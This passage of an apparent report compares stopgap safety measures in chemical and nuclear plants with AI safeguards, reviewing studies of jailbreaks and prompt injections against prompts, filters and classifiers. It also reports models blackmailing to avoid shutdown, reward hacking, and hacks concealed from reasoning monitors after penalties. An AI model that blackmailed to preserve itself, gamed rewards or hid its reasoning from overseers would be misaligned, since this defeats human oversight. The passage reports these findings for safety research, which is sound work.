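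### Temporary measures that stayed

Injury studies rarely follow what happens to a measure that an employer meant to replace. Accident inquiries and regulators' files are more useful here.

The best-known stopgap in the chemical industry is a bypass pipe at the Nypro works at Flixborough in England. In March 1974 staff found a crack in one of six reactors that processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. The official inquiry found that nobody had properly designed or tested the pipe as a whole. The post of works engineer was vacant at the time.

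The bypass had been in service for about two months, so even a three-month time limit would not have prevented the disaster. A stopgap has to be safe enough for the period it covers, however short.

Since 1992 a US rule on process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), has required employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals to think through most changes before making them. Their written procedures must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the time period it needs and who has to authorise it. The rule sets no maximum period, but an employer who follows it must consider how long a bypass will stay in place before installing it.

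US nuclear plants show what can happen without such a requirement. In 1975 a worker testing for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to separate or shield the cables needed to shut a reactor down safely.

When a fire barrier is faulty, a plant may use an "interim compensatory measure" without prior approval. A 2015 report for the NRC describes such measures as filling in until permanent repairs are complete. The usual measure is a fire watch, in which employees stand guard or patrol an area looking for signs of fire.

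*Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes a nuclear plant that had workers keep watch for fires (a "fire watch") for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance called for prompt repairs but set no limit on how long a plant could wait. The NRC also had no central record of which plants were relying on temporary measures like this.

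GAO recommended that the NRC define how long a plant could use a temporary measure and set deadlines for ending those that had run too long. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. In April 2009 the NRC told Congress that adequate compensatory measures gave comparable protection "regardless of how long" plants used them. It argued that plants had several layers of fire protection and that inspectors regularly checked a sample of the temporary measures.

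That position is hard to reconcile with what NRC officials had told GAO a year earlier. They said they preferred passive protection, such as fire barriers, because it was more reliable than human action. A fire watch replaces such a barrier with human action.

The NRC did start to monitor the problem by counting measures that had been in place for more than 18 months, according to GAO's *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012). The number of plant areas relying on them rose between June and December 2011. NRC officials thought that plants were using these measures while fixing a different problem, in which a fire could cause several electrical malfunctions at once, but they had not done an analysis to confirm this. They had expected the number to fall after a November 2012 deadline for that work, but by August 2012 they were no longer sure it would.

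In 2017 two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Beyond Nuclear, petitioned the NRC for binding rules on compensatory measures. Lochbaum (2017) made the petitioners' case in *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough*. He wrote that a dozen reactors still did not comply with the fire regulations and that some had used temporary measures for decades. At the Waterford plant in Louisiana, he wrote, a "continuous" fire watch had become someone walking past every 15 to 20 minutes. According to Lochbaum, the NRC objected but could not penalise the owner because it had no requirements for such measures. The NRC denied the petition in *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020).

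The NRC's confidence has some basis. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely. But serious fires are rare, so the clean record is weak evidence of how well a tired employee on patrol would handle one. It is even weaker evidence of how well patrols would work against an arsonist, who could wait for the patrol to pass.

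### Four questions to ask about a stopgap

The chemical and nuclear cases, together with some of the hospital studies, suggest four conditions that affect whether anyone replaces a stopgap. They are inferences from a few cases, and no controlled study here tested them. They can be put as questions:

1. When does the stopgap expire, and what happens on that date?
2. Which named person is responsible for replacing it?
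3. Has work on the replacement started?
4. Who bears a cost for as long as it stays?

An expiry date means that a fire watch ends unless somebody decides to extend it and gives a reason, rather than continuing until somebody decides to end it. The NRC's 18-month threshold did not have this effect, because it only determined which measures the agency counted. Setting a date for a chatbot's session limit would be equally ineffective if the company could let the date pass without making a decision.

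A named owner matters because a stopgap usually outlasts attention to the original incident. One programme to reduce injuries from lifting patients worked better while the hospital was introducing it than afterwards. The study reported shrinking funds, storage problems and a lack of designated staff. The owner also needs enough authority to pay for a permanent fix. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants told GAO that they always knew which temporary measures were in place, but headquarters rarely reviewed that information.

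Some stopgaps stay because no replacement is ready. The plant with faulty seals could have replaced them, but plants with defective fire wrap, a material that shields cables, had a harder problem. One widely used wrap, Thermo-Lag, failed fire tests in the 1980s. After early small-scale tests raised doubts about another, Hemyc, the NRC took more than ten years to complete large-scale tests of it. Prospects were better at plants that had begun permanent modifications. Operators at one told GAO that the modifications and a new risk analysis would end its long-term compensatory measures, most of which were fire watches. For an AI company, equivalent evidence that a stopgap will end would be a scheduled training run or a filter already in testing, not a general intention to improve the model.

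Cost can be a reason to replace a temporary fix or to keep it. A plant pays wages for a fire watch on every shift, so it has some reason to end the watch. But a permanent fix may require a large upfront payment. Officials at one reactor told GAO that a proposed requirement for automatic fire suppression, together with other planned rules, could cost them $12 million. The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006, partly because of such concerns. A line in a system prompt costs almost nothing to keep, so an AI company has even less financial reason than a plant to replace its temporary fix, unless managers create one.

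AI companies would need to choose carefully what they charge teams for. At the hospital that bought mobile lifts, recorded injuries fell soon after the lifts arrived, even though few staff used them. The hospital had also begun charging each clinical unit for its work injuries, and Dyreborg and colleagues thought the drop looked more like suppressed reporting than safer work. An AI company that charged a team for every reported incident could see reports fall for the same reason. Charging the team for each month the stopgap remains in place would encourage it to finish the replacement without giving it a reason to hide failures.

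## Attack tests of system prompts, safety training and filters

Few of the workplace studies involved anyone trying to defeat a safeguard, so they cannot show which fixes hold against a hostile user. AI researchers can test this directly by applying a fix and attacking it. They distinguish two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its maker forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email.

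### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against static attacks. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power and let it revise its attempts based on the defence's responses. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

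| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Safety training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Safety training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
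| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The prompt-based defences are the closest published equivalent to an operator adding a line to the system prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Static attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Adaptive attacks, of the same kinds that work on a model without the added instructions, succeeded over 95% of the time. The instructions blocked particular attacks but did not make the model harder to attack in general.

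Safety training failed in a similar way. Developers had trained the three models on examples of past attacks, hoping they would learn to resist new ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, reported as 2%, rose to 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition researchers had the same experience years earlier. Their training made models robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

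Filters did little better, although one of the four, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. The other three are small classifiers. The attackers could see each filter's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to getting through. Combining several filters did not stop them. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

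The contestants did at least as well as the automated attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, but these counts don't account for the number of attempts, so they don't show that Prompt Sandwiching is the better defence.

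The rates in the table do not rank the defences either. Nasr and colleagues warn that robustness figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because their study mostly followed each defence's original test. Some tests measured whether the model would answer harmful questions, others whether it would misuse a tool or print a particular phrase. The attack methods differed too. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not show that filters are better than safety training. The study shows a weakness common to prompts, training and filters, but does not establish whether the hierarchy of controls ranks them correctly.

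The result also shows little about how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they did not limit the attacker's computing power. A defence that falls after a day of automated search counts as broken just like one that falls in a minute, though it would protect much better against an attacker who gives up quickly.

### Layered defences and retries

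A smaller study allows a fairer comparison. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested each defence with the same 300 forbidden requests, automated attacker and judge. It used two small models with openly published weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The simplest defence was a self-reminder, a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests. The second was Spotlighting, and the layered defence combined both instructions with an output check, in which the model reread its replies outside the conversation and replaced any that looked harmful with a refusal. The static test used one fixed prompt per request, and the adaptive attacker had up to ten attempts.

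| Defence | Qwen: static | Qwen: adaptive | Llama: static | Llama: adaptive | False refusals (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6%, 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8%, 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4%, 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6%, 25.6% |

On Llama, the two instructions did equally well against fixed prompts, but under adaptive attack Spotlighting failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder. Anyone choosing between them from the static test alone would have missed this difference. Both are prompt instructions, so reliability can vary widely within one level of the hierarchy.

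Most of the rise came from the extra attempts. In a separate run on 100 of the requests, the attacker could not read Qwen's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. It still defeated the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, a difference that chance could explain. Making refusals less informative would therefore have helped little. If every attempt had had an independent 9.7% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on 64% of requests within ten tries. It succeeded on 45%, probably because some requests were much harder to get through than others.

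The output check accounted for nearly all of the layered defence's advantage. On Qwen in the static test, combining the two instructions brought attack success to 18.3%, barely below Spotlighting alone, and adding the check brought it to 9.7%. The two instructions also tended to fail together. Under adaptive attack, 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting also got past the self-reminder. These results directly support the expectation that fixes working through different parts of a system are less likely to fail together.

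But the check worked only as well as the model could recognise harm in its own writing. The same defence let through 45.0% of requests on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. On Llama, its lead over the self-reminder was so small that it could have been due to chance. A company would have to test such a defence on the model it uses.

A barrier can also fail because it is not applied to every request. In an earlier version of the design, Bayoumi and colleagues tried to spare harmless users by having a classifier decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. Bayoumi and colleagues then applied the protection to every request. This matches the lesson of the needle studies that the unprotected option should be removed.

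Applying the protection to everyone increased false refusals of harmless requests. The researchers measured these with 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble dangerous ones, so the rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience. Most false refusals came from the added instructions. The output check caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. In this study, the output check prevented more attacks than a second instruction did and caused fewer false refusals. That supports ranking a filter above a line in the system prompt, although the evidence comes from two small models and an attacker with only ten attempts.

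### Detectors and their false alarms

Some filters monitor a model's internal activity while it processes a message, rather than the text itself, looking for patterns typical of jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these detectors against an attacker who knew everything about both the model and the detector. HiddenDetect caught almost none of the attacks. On two models, 78% and 90% of the attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

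They then proposed their own detector, which tracks how the model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. It caught 95% of jailbreaks in one test, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Under adaptive attack it still caught 85%. This is unusually good, but the detector's designers ran the attacks themselves, and the designers of most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also reported near-zero attack success.

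A 5% false alarm rate is also far too high for a popular chatbot. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million messages, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag about 50,000 harmless messages, more than 500 false alarms for each attack caught. A company could still use the detector to choose messages for a slower, more accurate check.

Defences for AI agents that browse the web have done no better against adaptive attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations that relied on warnings in the prompt, detectors, or guards that inspect each proposed action. An attacker who knew how the defence worked and had up to ten rounds of revision succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Designs that restrict what an agent may do need separate tests.

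### Well-funded filters for a narrow subject

The most heavily tested filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks users' messages and one that checks the model's reply as it appears. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

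The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a subject. They reasoned that someone without expertise needs reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so one leaked answer matters much less than a universal jailbreak.

Participants could earn up to $15,000 by using one strategy to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. No one got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some participants extracted harmful information. One apparent success was due to an error in installing the filter, which let participants receive a little more text after the filter had flagged a reply.

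That prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A later version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 4.4% came from a fixed set of attacks, so it had the usual weakness of a static test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the work, describes a harder test. In February 2025, the company invited the public to try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours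 on the test.

According to Anthropic, two features of the trial made attacks easier than they would be in real life. An automatic grader told the attackers whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live product, it could retrain the filters when someone found a gap and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

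The next version of Anthropic's classifiers was cheaper to run and probably stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems in similar paid contests. It counted a breach when a single attack got a system to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Breaches and attempts | Computing cost relative to the first | Refusals on live traffic |
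|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter reading request and reply together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a larger filter for suspicious cases | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no computing power. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. It refused about one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on live traffic. At that rate, a million requests would lead to about 500 refusals, compared with 50,000 false alarms from a detector that is wrong 5% of the time.

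The probe was useful partly because it made different mistakes from the external classifiers. Its scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. On a fixed set of about 7,000 past jailbreak exchanges, the probe and a small classifier together beat a pair of external classifiers that used more compute. This result is consistent with Bayoumi and colleagues' finding about the output check, and it comes from a defence with far more resources.

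The breach counts are too small to rank the systems precisely. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches, with about a 12% chance of one or none even if the attempts were independent. The contests also used different questions, prizes and underlying models. The drop in required computation is much better established than the improvement in robustness.

Participants in a contest can also miss a universal jailbreak that exists. None of them found one for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

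Attacks that get past the filter can also make the model less accurate, so the attacker may receive instructions full of mistakes. When the researchers tested two attack strategies on a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

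### Expert hours as a measure

Success rates are hard to compare across such different tests, but the time an expert needs to find a breach roughly indicates a safeguard's practical value. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this by attacking leading companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

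An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to break one system's safeguards against requests about biological weapons. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. Because these were separate systems, the fortyfold difference doesn't measure the effect of any single fix. UK AISI associates the general improvement with extra layers of protection, including safety training, filters such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

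Protection was much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Sometimes AISI's testers did not need a jailbreak because the model answered a forbidden request directly. More capable models were not reliably safer. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort a company puts into them.

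Expert hours are a limited measure because they depend on the skill of a few testers, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. The hours can also fall when attackers get better tools. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for attacking filters, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. AISI warned that defences which examine one interaction at a time will struggle against the automated method, and recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead.

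### Setting a filter on a live product

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted more false refusals in order to miss fewer attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the company set its filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a minor jailbreak might get past the filters only for some of those requests, and not for anything dangerous.

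Within three days of the release, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. It imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that the company can close a particular gap quickly, but the result covers only one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a revised attack. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

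People disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction as broken. Anthropic replied to the Amazon report that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had not unlocked any of Fable 5's distinctive abilities. When a well-known hacker separately claimed to have extracted information about explosives and other subjects, the company told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a strict definition of a jailbreak, but a buyer would learn very little about danger from a count that includes every minor lapse.

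To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a scale with five levels. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to find. The system card for the later Fable 5.1, which reports its safety tests, says Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". If the card uses the draft scale, this finding covers only the highest level.

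The company was even more cautious about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than wait for a more precise filter. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which made wrongly blocking a request less disruptive than rejecting it outright. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but an adaptive attacker might get past it.

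The company used the broad biology filter as a stopgap and replaced it fairly quickly. Frustrated users gave the company a reason to keep working on it. There is no such pressure when a line in a system prompt does too little and nobody notices. User frustration can also push a company to loosen a filter too far.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Nasr and colleagues broke nearly every defense they tested, while Anthropic's contestants made thousands of attempts for each breach. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the two groups defined success. In most of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an attack succeeded if it produced one forbidden answer or action. Anthropic's researchers required one strategy to work on most or all of a set of questions. Anthropic's filters also failed by the looser standard. In the public trial, 339 people got past the first question, which is also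 the total number of participants the company reports, and only four got past the last.

The filters' task was also easier because it covered a narrow subject. Few people need detailed help with restricted chemicals, so a company can block the whole subject without inconveniencing many users. Harmful content in general has no such clear boundary. UK AISI similarly notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. The classifier results therefore don't show whether filters would stop a chatbot from insulting customers or encouraging self-harm, where acceptable and unacceptable replies may differ by only a few words.

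The attackers also had different resources. Some of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues used information that a customer of a hosted product would not have, such as a filter's confidence score. Anthropic's contestants could not see inside the system and had to spend their own time. But a large prize and an automatic grader gave them advantages over a real criminal, and four of them succeeded within a week. Narrow scope and limited access make filters hard, but not impossible, to defeat.

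A live product can make attacks harder still by banning accounts. The attackers in the research could fail as often as they liked, but a customer who keeps triggering a filter may lose access. UK AISI lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies use. The talk *Safeguards in 2025+* argues that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, so companies should make persistent malicious access harder and respond quickly once someone finds a way through.

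None of these experiments measured the effect of bans, but their results give a rough idea of it. Bayoumi and colleagues found that the attacker's first attempt succeeded about as often as a static attack and that most of the damage came from later attempts. A strict limit on retries would have removed much of the attacker's advantage in that test. Anthropic's final system faced 198,000 attempts in about 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. The one breach took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. If nearly all of those attempts were blocked and the company had banned each account after 100 blocked attempts, the attacker would have needed about 34 accounts.

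Banning accounts would deter a casual user much more than an organised group, which can buy or share accounts. A banned attacker can also use what they have learned on the next account. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from another person may never trigger the filter.

Bans also make false alarms more serious. At one refusal in 2,000 requests, a heavy user could trigger the filter several times a year without doing anything wrong. The false alarms would probably fall mostly on biologists, security engineers and others whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to catch. A company that bans people automatically after a few alarms would lose some of these customers. Having staff review each case instead requires enough reviewers to keep up, which makes the ban partly an administrative control.

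Developers cannot ban people from using open-weight models, which users can attack as often as they like without the developer knowing. Developers also cannot repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. UK AISI found that these models took far less time to break than well-defended hosted ones.

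## Experiments on retraining and removing knowledge

Retraining counts as substitution only if the new model lacks the old one's fault, and a better test score does not prove that the fault is gone. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on a chosen set of examples. A model can do well because the fault is gone, because it has learned to behave only in situations like the examples, or because it has learned to hide the fault.

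### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models acted as agents in fictional workplaces. Models from several companies sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models. They measured it with three "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

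The researchers first tried fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had resisted the temptation, selected from its answers to thousands of similar dilemmas they had generated. The rate fell only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with added instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted these instructions before training. The model's actions in the new examples were no better than before, but it was more likely to explain the ethical reasons for them. Training on these examples worked much better.

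In another dataset, the dilemma was faced by a user who had a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The model only gave advice. The table compares the results, with size measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
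| Similar dilemmas, model resists and reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice dataset matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, though it looked much less like the test.

The difference was larger on a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The narrow training had mostly removed the developer's ability to see the problem, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky.

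Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

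The content of the advice mattered more than its subject. As the last step in preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. A company may therefore get very little from thousands of examples of acceptable behaviour if they don't show why the behaviour is right.

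### What the model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to a gap in the training. Nearly all the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were conversations in which the model had no tools. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

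To change what the model fell back on, the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Few of these related to the test scenarios, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

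Earlier training can also change what a fix teaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents describing how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples, and found that the models could end up with different values. A developer who gives a deployed model a small round of fine-tuning therefore cannot predict the effect from the new examples alone.

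In Anthropic's more recent *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice and stories, which show that some training carries over much better than most. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% on their honeypots does not guarantee safety in other situations, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models become more capable.

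Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. The developer has to judge whether an incident is the whole fault or a symptom of a wider one. Even then, training against one jailbreak may leave its variants working, as Nasr and colleagues found with defences trained on known attacks.

### Penalties that teach concealment

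Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that grades it. A developer who finds a model planning such shortcuts might be tempted to penalise the plans.

Google learned by accident what such a penalty can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

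During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the fix by the reasoning alone would therefore have thought it a success.

If hacks increased in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so the number that someone reading the reasoning would miss roughly quadrupled.

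In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning hacking, though it comes from one pair of runs. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The hospital that charged its units for work injuries may have suppressed reports of them in a similar way.

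Concealment can also arise without a penalty aimed at the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the models hacked while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

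Dropping the KL penalty led to more misbehaviour on other tests, so the developer had to choose between a model that misbehaved more widely and one whose written reasoning was misleading.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also says OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. For now, a developer who retrains a model to stop it cheating needs evidence beyond its written reasoning, such as an inspection of the finished work.

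### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from an existing model so that the model cannot explain it, however it reasons. One common method trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject disrupts its internal activity, while its activity on other text stays nearly the same. Afterwards, the model may do little better than guessing on questions about the subject.

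A model that gives wrong answers after this kind of training may still have the knowledge. The training only has to change the weights enough to produce wrong answers, and preventing the model from retrieving a fact may take a much smaller change than erasing it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases facts from a model or only hides them. They divided the facts a model was supposed to have unlearned into two groups, chosen so that knowing one would not help anyone guess the other. They then retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If unlearning had erased both groups, this retraining would have taught the model nothing about the second, but the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the second group.

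Retraining a model on unrelated material can restore knowledge it had unlearned. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with a leading method and fine-tuned it on ten unrelated examples. This brought back most of the hazardous capability.

These experiments assume an attacker who can retrain the model, which most users of a hosted chatbot cannot do. Unlearning may therefore still protect against casual misuse of a hosted product. It protects less well against determined users, who can sometimes recover the capability through prompting alone, according to Ziosi and colleagues. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, even harmless training might reverse the unlearning.

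Unlearning of this kind makes hazardous knowledge harder to reach but leaves it in the model, like a solvent locked in a cupboard at work. It is useful, but it doesn't belong at the top of the hierarchy of controls, where removing the hazard ranks.

### Knowledge left out of training

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. This requires training a new model from scratch, which is far slower and more expensive than adjusting an existing one.

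In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a training set and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text.

The filtered models substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, equivalent to more than two thousand books. By the researchers' measure, they withstood over ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

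Filtering training data is harder to undo than unlearning, probably because an attacker has to teach the filtered model the subject rather than just restore access to what it already knows. That takes suitable texts and computing power, and anyone who can assemble the texts already has much of the dangerous information.

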